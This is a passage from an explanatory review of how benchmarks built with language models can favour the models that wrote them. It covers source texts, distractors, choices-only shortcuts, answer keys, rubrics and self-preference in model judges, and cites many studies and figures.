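One possible cause of the bias is that each model wrote a source text and its English translation together in the main experiment, which might lead it to avoid sentences it could not translate. To test this, the researchers had the models write source texts alone. On MetricX, where lower scores are better, Gemini's score for Bemba was 8.49 when it wrote only the source texts and 2.73 when it also wrote the translations. GPT-4.1's score fell from 5.33 to 4.76, and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89. Writing the two together therefore made the texts easier, especially for Gemini.

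However, texts that are easier for every model would not change a ranking, and the self-bias hardly depended on whether the models wrote the references. For Bemba, with the models also grading, Gemini's self-bias was −0.591 when they wrote references and −0.515 when they did not. The corresponding figures were −0.202 and −0.253 for GPT-4.1, and −0.617 and −0.763 for Claude. Something in the source texts must therefore have favored the models that wrote them.

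Xu and colleagues measured how much the texts resembled one another using chrF, which scores the overlap between short strings of characters from 0 to 100. For each text, they averaged the scores of the five most similar texts from a given model, then averaged the results over all texts. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against its other texts, even though these were on different topics, but only 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. Gemini's and Claude's texts were also more similar to other texts from the same model than to texts from the other models, though Claude's scored only about two points higher against each other than against Gemini's.

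In 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts and 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's, phrases recurred so often that the researchers classed the text as degenerate. Claude wrote no such texts. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about cell phones, ends with the same word repeated dozens of times. Gemini translated this as an ordinary sentence about "carrying out various other activities", which a grader could easily take for a good translation. When the models translated Gemini's degenerate Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition in English 81.1 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 86.5 percent and Claude 94.6 percent. This is a case of a model coping better with its own writing than other models do. But a competent reader of Bemba would have thrown these texts out, so part of the measured bias comes from items that should not have been in a test.

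If repetition causes the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 most similar to one another, the 50 least similar, and a random 50. They then measured the bias from writing alone for Bemba and Aymara.

| Subset of texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
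| Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

Bias fell steadily as the texts became more varied, which supports the explanation. Filtering is less impressive as a remedy. The random subset is the fairer comparison, since nobody would deliberately build a test from the most repetitive texts, and filtering improved on it by only 0.04 to 0.10. When the models also graded, the improvement was 0.09 for Gemini and 0.02 for Claude, and there was none for GPT-4.1. Filtering also meant discarding three out of every four texts.

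### How far the translation results extend

Low-resource languages, which have little training text, probably make the problem look larger than it would in an English test. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara, the bias was never more than 0.15 of a place and did not consistently favor the writer. The English texts were more varied, and each model's texts no longer resembled one another more than they resembled the competing models' texts.

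A second experiment, with chatbot questions, gave mostly similar results. Gemini's bias was −0.385 in Bemba but close to zero in English and Korean. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a bias of −0.205 in English, −0.208 in Korean and −0.218 in Bemba, so its advantage does not seem to depend on weak language skills. The paper's summary describes bias in English and Korean as near zero and does not mention this exception.

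The study also uses the other two models' tests as its standard of truth. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 each favor themselves, Claude does worse on their tests, and the formula counts this as bias in Claude's favor. Claude's −0.550 therefore probably includes some of its competitors' self-bias. The separate metric fixes this only for the grading, because the competitors still wrote the comparison texts. Human rankings would be a better standard, and three models are too few to provide a large group of neutral tests to average over.

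This casts little doubt on the basic finding, since all three models favored themselves on average, but the size of the effect is less certain. The effect also matters mainly when the models being compared perform similarly. When the same three models tested weaker ones (Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen3-32B) on Bemba, all three ranked them in the same order.

### Questions that are harder for students

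A classroom experiment in *LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) suggests that a test can become easier for models without becoming easier for people. The instructor of an operating systems course at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville had written 32 multiple-choice questions, and ChatGPT supplied an alternative version of 24 of them. Each student received one version or the other at random. The researchers analyzed the results of 23 students.

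The instructor accepted a ChatGPT question only if it was clear, had exactly one correct answer, and seemed to require about as much work as the original. Most of ChatGPT's attempts failed this check, and for five questions it never produced an acceptable alternative. Students still scored lower on the accepted ChatGPT questions, averaging 74 percent compared with 83 percent on the instructor's. They could not reliably tell which were which.

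ChatGPT's questions were also closer to the course textbook, with an average similarity of 0.21 against 0.14 for the instructor's. Witsken and colleagues think the textbook was probably in ChatGPT's training data because it is widely available online. The students may have relied on lecture notes, and they were used to the way their instructor asked questions. A language model would have had long exposure to the textbook but none to the lectures. Wording close to the textbook's could therefore make questions easier for a model and harder for a student, though the researchers did not test any model on the questions.

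The nine-point gap is also weakly supported. The average for the instructor's questions includes eight that had no ChatGPT version, which account for about 40 percent of the responses in that average. If those eight were unusually easy, they would create a gap by themselves. The statistical test also treated 714 responses from 23 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the experiment gives benchmark authors a reason not to use human scores to check whether a model-written test is too easy for models.

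## Wrong answer options written by a model

A clear question with the right answer in the key can still make a poor item if the wrong options are easy to rule out. A distractor should compete with the correct answer. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, cite a common guideline from school testing: each distractor should attract at least a small share of test-takers, often put at about 5 percent, except on questions so easy that more than 90 percent get them right. If nobody would pick two of the three distractors, a four-option question is really a two-option question, and a blind guess is right half the time. (In tests of AI agents, irrelevant documents can also serve as distractors.)

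Some distractors written by models are obviously wrong, which makes an item easier. Others are accidentally right, which makes it harder, because a test-taker who picks one loses a point for a correct answer. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) reports both problems in its system for building mathematics tests from proofs. Some of the system's model-written distractors contained glaring inconsistencies, and others were ambiguous or even true.

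### How a wrong option gives itself away

Suppose the author of the engineering quiz asks why engineers replaced Smeaton's Eddystone lighthouse in 1882. The author writes the correct option, and a model writes the other three. (These options are made up.)

- A. The tower was no longer strong enough to support the heavier lamps required at that time.
- B. The sea was eating away the rock under it.
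- C. The tower was no longer spacious enough to accommodate the larger crews required at that time.
- D. The tower was no longer close enough to the major shipping routes in use at that time.

A reader who has not seen the question could still pick B. It is about half as long as the other options, and its tone is plainer. The other three share a sentence pattern and are wrong in the same way, because each gives a general reason why an old building might be out of date. B gives a specific cause.

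A model can also reveal the answer by copying it too closely. Suppose each distractor changes one detail of the correct option:

- Smeaton built it of granite in the 1750s.
- Rudyerd built it of granite in the 1750s.
- Smeaton built it of oak in the 1750s.
- Smeaton built it of granite in the 1690s.

Smeaton, granite and the 1750s each appear in three of the four options, so a reader can find the answer by picking the option that contains all three.

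### ChatGPT's distractors in LvBench

*LvBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of film comprehension, with 20,061 five-option questions about 100 movies. The team first tried two prompts to get ChatGPT to write the distractors, and gave up on both. One prompt gave ChatGPT the question and the correct answer and asked for four wrong answers of about the same length. The other gave it only the correct answer and asked it to change one or two characters, objects or events at a time.

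ChatGPT's distractors tended to be longer than the human-written answers, despite the instruction about length, and they resembled one another in structure. One question asked why a character in *Titanic* suddenly felt down. All four distractors restated that he felt down before giving a reason, while the human answer began with the reason.

The researchers tested FrozenBiLM, a small video model, on each version. It scored 79.6 percent with distractors from the first prompt, 54.2 percent with those from the second, and 31.5 percent with human-written ones, where chance was 20 percent. The 31.5 percent matches the model's score after training on *LvBench* questions, so the researchers probably trained it on ChatGPT's distractors too, and it could learn their patterns. A model without such training might gain less from ChatGPT's distractors.

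Zhang and colleagues went back to human writers and gave them rules aimed at these cues. Distractors had to match the correct answer in length, and the two average lengths were 17.4 and 17.5 words. Writers had to revise any distractor whose meaning was too close to the correct answer. When the correct answer was long, they had to change at least two parts of it, which makes it harder to find the answer by counting details. People who answered without the film or its subtitles still got 40.2 percent right. General knowledge probably explains some of that, but human-written options can contain clues too.

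### Similar distractors from different models

Models newer than the 2023 version of ChatGPT can follow an instruction about length, but more recent evidence suggests that they still write distractors differently than people do. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, had five models (three sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B) write new distractors for four sets of science questions. The models often produced the same distractors as one another but seldom the ones that people had written. Mixing several generators may therefore do little to make the options look human-written, much as it does little to broaden a list of topics.

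The main subject of the study is a cue that a reader would struggle to see, which is how much text about each option exists. The researchers searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest to all the options taken together, and then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. The option with the most passages counts as the most prevalent. On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, always choosing the most prevalent option gave these results:

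| Who wrote the distractors | Correct answers from always choosing the most prevalent option |
|---|---|
| People | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | 39.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 20.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.4% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent. The human-written distractors already gave away some information about the answer, and the Qwen models' distractors gave away more. Distractors from Gemma and GPT-OSS were instead often more prevalent than the answer, and their results on the three university question sets were close to chance. Model-written distractors therefore do not all share this cue, and a benchmark author would have to check each generator separately.

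A human reviewer might not notice a difference in prevalence between the correct answer and the distractors. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people the answer options without the questions and asked which term most of the public would recognize. In most sets, people did not consider the correct answer more recognizable than the distractors. The researchers did not test whether language models use prevalence when they answer, so the effect on scores is unknown.

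### Hiding the question

The standard test for such cues is choices-only accuracy, which is how often a model picks the right option when it sees the options without the question. A score well above chance suggests that the options give something away, but a habit of picking one letter can produce a high score too. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models 8,128 four-option exam questions for Ukrainian judges with the question hidden. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent. It answered A 92 percent of the time, however, and A was correct for 29.0 percent of the items. Its habit alone would earn

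0.92 × 29.0 + 0.00 × 24.5 + 0.07 × 24.1 + 0.01 × 22.3 ≈ 28.6 percent,

where each term multiplies how often the model picks a letter by how often that letter is correct. Almost nothing remains for the content of the options to explain. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent on the same items, while its habits would have earned it only 25.0.

People wrote these options, so human writing does not guarantee a low choices-only score. Ovcharov started with 11,990 questions and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the choices alone, until Haiku scored only 20.4 percent on the rest. GPT-5.6 still got more than half of the remaining questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3 percent. The questions had been public since 2024, but further checks found no sign that memorization explained these scores. A low choices-only score from one model is therefore weak evidence that a stronger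 model cannot guess the answers.

A high score from the answer options alone is not always a problem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might also pick the soda can by inferring that the question is about recycling, which takes some of the knowledge the item is meant to test.

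To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess a different question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83 percent, but only 6 percent of items had a shortcut by this definition. The method relies on another model to judge whether the guessed question matches the original, and that model agreed with human judgments 82 percent of the time.

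### Whether guessable items raise scores

Balepur and colleagues tested ten models on 12 benchmarks and found that, in most cases, the models did worse on items with shortcuts than on items without them. If shortcuts inflated scores, the models should have done better on those items.

| Benchmark | How its authors made it | Accuracy, items with shortcuts | Accuracy, items without |
|---|---|---|---|
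| SuperGPQA | experts with model assistance | 53% | 47% |
| HellaSwag | model-generated | 74% | 79% |
| MMLU | student exams | 76% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA | written by its authors | 60% | 78% |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | | 73% | 77% |

SuperGPQA was the only benchmark on which accuracy was higher for items with shortcuts. Removing all such items did not change the ranking of the ten models and hardly changed their scores.

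This is good evidence that shortcuts do not badly distort the rankings of those ten models on these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that shortcuts do not raise scores, because the comparison uses different questions. An odd or confusing question is hard to answer and hard to guess from its options, and the difficulty of guessing makes it more likely to end up in the shortcut group. A fairer test would keep the question and change only the distractors. *LvBench* did this, and the score rose by as much as 48 points, though with a weak model and distractors that ChatGPT wrote in 2023.

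### MMLU-Pro's extra options

The best-known test with model-written distractors is *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which was meant to be a harder version of MMLU. By 2024 the leading models all scored about 86 or 87 percent on MMLU, whose questions have four options. MMLU-Pro has a larger share of college-level problems and up to ten options per question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra options. About 83 percent of the 12,032 questions have the full ten, according to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026). Scores fell to 72.6 percent for GPT-4o and 63.7 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, and the gap between the two grew from 1 point to 9.

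Later audits found that the extra options were not as good as they had seemed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10 percent. If the trained model could recognize all six options added in MMLU-Pro, it would be choosing among the original four and should score about 39 percent. The match may be a coincidence, because the two tests contain partly different questions, but it is what one would expect if a trained guesser could rule out the added options almost every time.

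Chandak and colleagues found similar problems in other tests with model-written options. Shown only the options, their trained model scored 34 percent on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10 percent, and 61 percent on a copy of MMLU written entirely by a model. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A developer who trained a model on similar items could therefore raise its score without improving its knowledge, even if no test question leaked.

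The audit by Balepur and colleagues found shortcuts in 12 percent of the items in MMLU and the same share in MMLU-Pro. But the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7 percent in MMLU to 17 percent in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10 to 22 percent. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes. The key is "zero", but a model-written distractor, "does not change", is also correct.

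Such errors explain some of MMLU-Pro's difficulty. Across the ten models in the audit, average accuracy was 79 percent on MMLU and 63 percent on MMLU-Pro. If an extra 12 percent of items have a second correct answer, and models choose the one not marked correct half the time, this alone would account for about 6 points of the 16-point drop. The estimate is rough because language models made the judgments behind the error rates, but the test is probably much easier than its scores suggest.

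### Distractors that pass more checks

Most of these failures come from general-purpose models following a prompt. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) instead trained Llama-3.3-70B to write wrong options, using almost 100,000 questions from existing tests. It replaced every wrong option in MMLU with one from the trained model and ran 21 models on both versions. The rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.99), and scores on the new version were about 5 points lower on average.

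This is a strong result for someone who only wants to rank models, but it is less clear why the scores fell. The new distractors may be more tempting, or more of them may be accidentally correct, as in MMLU-Pro. Human ratings on other tasks suggest that both happen. On a scale from 1 to 5, D-GEN's distractors for reading comprehension scored 4.42 for how well they mislead, while those from the same Llama model without the training scored 3.33. But D-GEN's distractors for commonsense questions scored only 3.76 for being clearly wrong. One such question asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting her assignment. The answer marked correct is that she made up an excuse, but one of the distractors, that she got in trouble, is also plausible.

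Byun and Choi also measured how uncertain three models were about their answers, and found little difference between the old and new distractors. All of these checks included the question, so they cannot show whether the new options contain cues to the correct answer.

*SciCustom* (2026), a framework for building custom science tests, comes closer. It had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 500 generated questions, and their distractors averaged 7.9 out of 10 for scientific plausibility. Given only the options and a simplified question, without the scientific context, the model's accuracy dropped to 22 percent, close to chance. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model. Haiku also scored below chance on the Ukrainian exam, yet GPT-5.6 could answer about half of it blind.

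*Proof2Hybrid* uses several models to filter its distractors. Each model judges each distractor several times, and the system keeps a distractor if most, but not nearly all, of the verdicts are "wrong". With 20 verdicts, the widest setting keeps distractors that received 11 to 18 verdicts of "wrong". This removes the obvious distractors. It also removes many that are ambiguous or true, because a model that finds no error tends to call a statement correct. However, the filter favors distractors that fooled the models used for filtering, so it could make the test unfairly hard for those models.

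Another approach is to reuse existing answers as wrong options instead of writing new ones. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 exam questions with correct answers to other questions of similar type and length. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy when shown only the options fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, while its accuracy with the question visible fell only from 79.2 to 74.6 percent. On these figures, the replacement options look like a real improvement. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, since a guesser could do the opposite of what the model does, but avoiding the model's pick and choosing at random among the other three options would give only about 28 percent.

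### Whether the generator gains

Almost all of this evidence concerns advantages that any model could use. No study here clearly shows that a model gains more than other models from distractors it wrote itself. A model might score higher on these questions because it recognizes its own style and rules those options out, or lower because it wrote options that it finds plausible.

The most direct evidence again comes from Ovcharov, who had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 questions. With the question hidden, Sonnet picked the right answer 38.1 percent of the time with its own distractors and 27.4 percent with the human-written ones. The difference of about 11 points is within the margin of error, which is roughly 12 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Even with a larger sample, results from other models would be needed to tell whether Sonnet has a particular advantage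 with its own distractors, since they might be easier for all models.

Other results give no sign of an advantage. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra options in MMLU-Pro but fell further behind GPT-4o on that test, though the harder questions could explain that. In the *D-GEN* experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 6.1 points with the new distractors, while Ministral-8B, which had almost the same score on the original test, lost about 5.6. The untrained Llama-3.3-70B became slightly less certain of its answers in all four subject areas. If it could recognize the distractors written by its trained version, it should have become more certain. But D-GEN learned to imitate distractors from existing tests, so it may have lost much of Llama's usual style.

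Rankings alone are even weaker evidence about bias. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez et al., 2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B to write distractors for a video test about young children's social behavior. That model ranked eighth of 17 on the public part of the test, while two newer Qwen models ranked first and second. Without scores on the same questions with other distractors, neither result is strong evidence for or against self-bias or family bias.

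A better experiment would test several models on the same questions, with distractors written by each model in turn, much as Xu and colleagues did with translation texts. Until someone runs it, Ovcharov recommends the easy precaution of not generating distractors with a model from any family that the benchmark will test.

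## Reference answers and scoring rubrics written by a model

It is unclear whether a model gains from writing its own distractors, but writing the answer key can raise its score much more directly. If the key contains the model's mistakes, the model gets marks for repeating them, which was the largest source of self-bias in the *Silencer* experiments. The problem is less visible in essay questions, where a model that writes the scoring rubric (a list of criteria, each worth some points) may choose criteria that match the answer it would have given anyway.

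### Marks for repeating a mistake

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 percent of a test's items correctly, and A writes the answer key. (The numbers are made up.) B's answers compare with the key as follows.

| Share of items | A's key | B's answer | Does B get the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | right | right | yes |
| 14% | right | wrong | no |
| 14% | wrong | right | no, despite being right |
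| 5% | wrong | the same wrong answer | yes, despite being wrong |
| 1% | wrong | a different wrong answer | no |

B is marked correct on 66 + 5 = 71 percent of the items. A matches its own key on 95 percent, so it scores 24 points higher than B, although the two models are equally good. Even a model that never made a mistake would score only 80, 15 points below A, because the key is wrong on the other 20 percent of the items.

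An error rate of 20 percent is more than twice what the BenchMaker team found when they checked questions by hand. But it is plausible for questions near the limit of the generator's ability, which are the ones benchmark authors most want.

### Why a model agrees with its own key

Yuan and colleagues give a short proof that models do better, on average, on labels they wrote themselves. For a given question, each of T models has some probability pᵢ(y) of giving each possible answer y. A model writes the label by drawing an answer from these probabilities, and takes the test by drawing again. The two draws match with a probability equal to the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all answers. If model j writes the label and model i answers, the probability is the sum of pᵢ(y) × pⱼ(y). Averaging over the models and subtracting gives

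average score on own labels − average score over all label writers = 1/(2T²) × sum of (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

where the sum covers every ordered pair of models and every answer. Squares cannot be negative, so models do at least as well on their own labels, and the advantage grows as their answers diverge.

Suppose two models are asked who designed the Eddystone lighthouse that entered service in 1759. Model A answers "Rudyerd" 80 percent of the time and "Smeaton" 20 percent, while model B answers "Smeaton" 90 percent of the time and "Rudyerd" 10 percent. If A writes the reference answer and is then asked the question again, its two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For B, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If one model writes the reference answer and the other is tested, their answers match with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

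The proof is correct, but it has no term for the true answer, so it compares a model's own labels only with other models' labels and not with correct ones. Suppose that each time a model attempts an item, it independently has an 80 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 20 percent chance of giving one particular wrong answer. It would score 80 on a correct key but only 68 on its own. Any other model with the same probabilities would also score 68 on that key, so the first model would gain nothing by writing it. Model A scored 95 in the first example only because its mistakes were stable across attempts.

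The result also holds for models on average, not for every model. For example, a model that gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time will match an answer key it wrote itself 52 percent of the time. It would match 60 percent of the time if the key came from a different model that always gave the first answer.

Finally, the proof assumes that the label and the test answer come from the same process. It does not apply if a program computes the label or the generator copies it from a source document, because the label then no longer depends on what the model would answer. A model that writes a faulty program can still introduce its own mistake into the answer key, however. Other procedures increase the advantage, such as having the generator answer several times and keeping the most common answer, which removes random errors but keeps consistent ones. Model A's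 label for the lighthouse question would then nearly always be "Rudyerd", and its chance of a match would rise from 68 to about 80 percent.

### Mistakes that models share

B also gets undeserved marks when it makes the same mistake as A. Compared with a correct key, its score changes by

shared mistakes − right answers that the key marks wrong

which is 5 − 14 = −9 points in the first example. How a real model would fare depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

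*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs of models that were both wrong picked the same option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks. In the second set, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

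These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong options are tempting to everyone, including people. The official keys also contain errors, and when two models give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, the method counts this as a shared mistake.

Choosing a generator from a different developer helps only somewhat, because strong models from competing companies can still share many mistakes. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. In the second set, the increase was about 7 points for models from the same company and about 5 points for the more accurate models.

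Kim and colleagues also tested the situation in the first example. They used the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the key and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, and stronger ones scored too low. Some models from the same developer as the key model gained considerably more than the rest.

This pattern suggests that a model about as accurate as the key's author gains roughly as many points from errors in the key as it loses, so the 71 for B is probably too low. If A and B are both wrong on 12.5 percent of the test and choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those items, B gains 7.5 points from shared mistakes, loses 7.5 on right answers that are marked wrong, and scores 80, still 15 points behind A.

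Measurements from 2026 also show strong overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they made forecasts on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This contrast may be exaggerated, because the human range comes from other research and because an event that surprises everyone makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

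The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Kim and colleagues count only items that both models get wrong, which would give 5/6, or 83 percent, in the first example. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts every item that at least one model gets wrong, which would give 5/34, or 15 percent. A benchmark author who wants to know how many undeserved marks B will get needs the share of all items on which B repeats a mistake in the key, which is 5 percent in this example.

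Shared mistakes also weaken the popular remedy of having several models vote on each answer. On the Colombian law test, the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. An answer key written by vote would have been wrong on nearly one question in six, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of them. Such a key would also favor models that tend to side with the majority.

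In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models took turns writing a question and a reference answer. The other seven then answered the question and graded the answers. Scores among the three OpenAI models were 9 points higher than scores between them and the other five models. Shared mistakes in the reference answers could explain this, but so could the choice of questions or lenient grading. No model answered its own questions, so the experiment cannot show self-bias.

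### Rubrics for open-ended answers

A rubric can raise scores without containing a single false statement, simply by leaving out what the tested models tend to miss. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, a test built on real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families, give an example rubric for the question of whether a vegan diet stalls the disease. It has 45 points:

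- 10 for saying that no definitive evidence supports any dietary change
- 10 for describing studies of plant-based diets in other cancers
- 10 for recommending a talk with an oncologist and a nutritionist
- 15 for five details about digestion and nutrition in pancreatic cancer

A sensible but generic response that covered only the first three items would get 30 of the 45 points, or 67 percent. If a model wrote the rubric and left out the five details, which are worth the other 15 points, the same response would get 100 percent.

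Zhao and colleagues compared two sets of rubrics for 282 questions. Cancer specialists in training wrote one set, and models helped polish and merge their criteria. GPT-5 wrote the other, using the same guidelines and much the same sample responses. GPT-5 then graded 22 models with both sets. Average scores were 17.9 points higher under the GPT-5 rubrics, and the top score rose from 82.3 to 95.2 percent. Eighteen of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking.

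The rise is mostly general inflation. GPT-5 graded with both sets of rubrics, so its strictness or leniency as a judge cannot by itself explain the rise, although it may have read its own criteria more generously. As a test-taker, GPT-5 scored 78.4 percent with the specialists' rubrics, and no model scored above 95.2 percent with the new ones, so it gained at most 16.8 points, less than the average model. This is weak evidence against self-bias, because strong models had less room to improve. Grok-4 is a fairer comparison because it started at a similar 80.4 percent. It finished first with the new rubrics, so GPT-5 gained at most 2 points more than Grok-4 did.

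Models in the Khmer writing test described earlier scored higher against reference answers from their own family. There is reason to expect a similar effect from rubrics, though no published experiment seems to have had several models write rubrics for the same questions and measured how much each model's score gained from its own. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics from one model are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those of other models. If each model's rubrics reflect a distinct standard for a good answer, its own answers may also meet that standard better than its competitors' answers do.

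The evidence on the quality of model-written rubrics is much clearer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge and found that model-written rubrics were far less useful than expert ones. The survey reports an average accuracy gain of 27 percent from switching to human rubrics. It also cites a case in which a simple model-written rubric lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6 percent with no rubric to 42.9 percent.

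Rankings may be less stable than *PanCanBench* suggests. *GenRubric* (2026) used 700 requests with expert rubrics, mostly in medicine, finance and law, and responses from eight models. When Qwen3.5-397B wrote the rubrics, the rank correlation with the experts' results was only 0.29. The findings probably differ because *PanCanBench* compares averages over 282 questions, so disagreements about individual responses largely cancel, and because it covers a wide range of models, which are easier to rank.

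The strongest evidence for model-written rubrics comes from tests that already have a human answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a strong model reads an existing exam once and turns it into a rubric. Using that rubric, small, cheap judges gave nearly the same scores as expensive ones and did not favor models from their own families. Almost all of the benefit came from the official answer. The model here mainly transcribes decisions that an examiner has already made, so it has little chance to add its own mistakes.

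### When a model judges with a human-written rubric

A model can also favor itself as a judge, even when people wrote every criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied this with HealthBench, a medical test with 48,562 human-written criteria. Twelve models answered the questions and judged all the answers, one criterion at a time. The researchers compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five models, after correcting for how strict the judge was in general.

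GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many, but these were the extremes. The median excess was only about half a point, and five of the twelve models scored themselves slightly too low. The comparison depends on the five-model vote being right. If GPT-5's higher scores reflected real merits that the vote did not capture, the method would count this as bias.

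A second experiment avoids that problem by using computer programs, which can be tested by running them. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 20 times as often as code from unrelated models. GPT-5's own failures may be harder to spot, but the ratio was still mostly between 7 and 15 among outputs of similar difficulty. Such errors were rare, as 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but they show that a judge can be biased even when the criteria are clear. In a third experiment, on following instructions, a vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

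Another medical test suggests that a rubric does little to reduce this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models using a rubric to rank sets of eight answers placed their own 1.22 positions higher than other judges did. Without the rubric, they placed them 1.26 positions higher.

The wording of a rubric can also affect verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. They also gave the judge pairs of responses, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7 percent of the pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, so stronger judges may do much better.

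These findings all concern judging. Clinicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so GPT-5's 4.6 points are not evidence that models gain from rubrics they write. A benchmark in which one model both writes the rubric and grades the responses is open to bias from both steps, and replacing only the judge would not change the rubric.

### Keeping people in charge of the key

Some benchmarks rely heavily on models for the questions but have people decide the final answers. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand research papers. It draws on public exchanges between reviewers and the papers' authors, which GPT-4o split into single comments and replies. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each turned these into questions and answers. Human annotators then chose the better version without knowing which model had written it, or rewrote the item themselves, and a reviewer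 checked the result.

| Who wrote the revised version | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 29.20% | 11.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.15% | 22.48% |
| People | 18.65% | 65.53% |

People wrote about two-thirds of the answer revisions but less than a fifth of the question revisions. The facts in the other answers should also have a human source, since they come from the authors' replies and the annotators checked them against the final paper. The wording may still favor GLM and DeepSeek models, which are among those tested. The work took 5 to 6 minutes per question, or roughly 1,300 to 1,600 hours for the 15,682 items in the validation and test sets. Chen and colleagues left the 45,651 training items as the models wrote them.

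Human answers can also be wrong. One question is why a method called RAFT was not tested on reasoning-based questions, and the reference answer is that such tasks were outside the paper's scope. But according to GPT-5's output, the paper does include such a test, on HotpotQA. An author's reply to a critical reviewer is authoritative but not always neutral.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, separates the two jobs more strictly. Its test, CORE-100, checks whether models account for unstated constraints. For example, a model that recommends walking to a car wash 50 meters away misses that the car must get there too. Each scenario has one version with the constraint and one without, and the two differ by only a few words, such as "couch" and "lamp" in a question about carrying something home.

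Claude drafted the scenarios, but human ratings alone determined the correct answers and which scenarios to keep. Five people rated each version. A scenario stayed only if at least four of them agreed on the better action, their average confidence was high enough, and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed, and the researchers finalized the texts before any model saw them. Claude's own mistakes so could not enter the answer key, but its choice of situations and its wording could still have favored the Claude models. The two Claude models ranked fourth and sixth of ten on the main score, so there is no sign of a large advantage, though a small one is possible.

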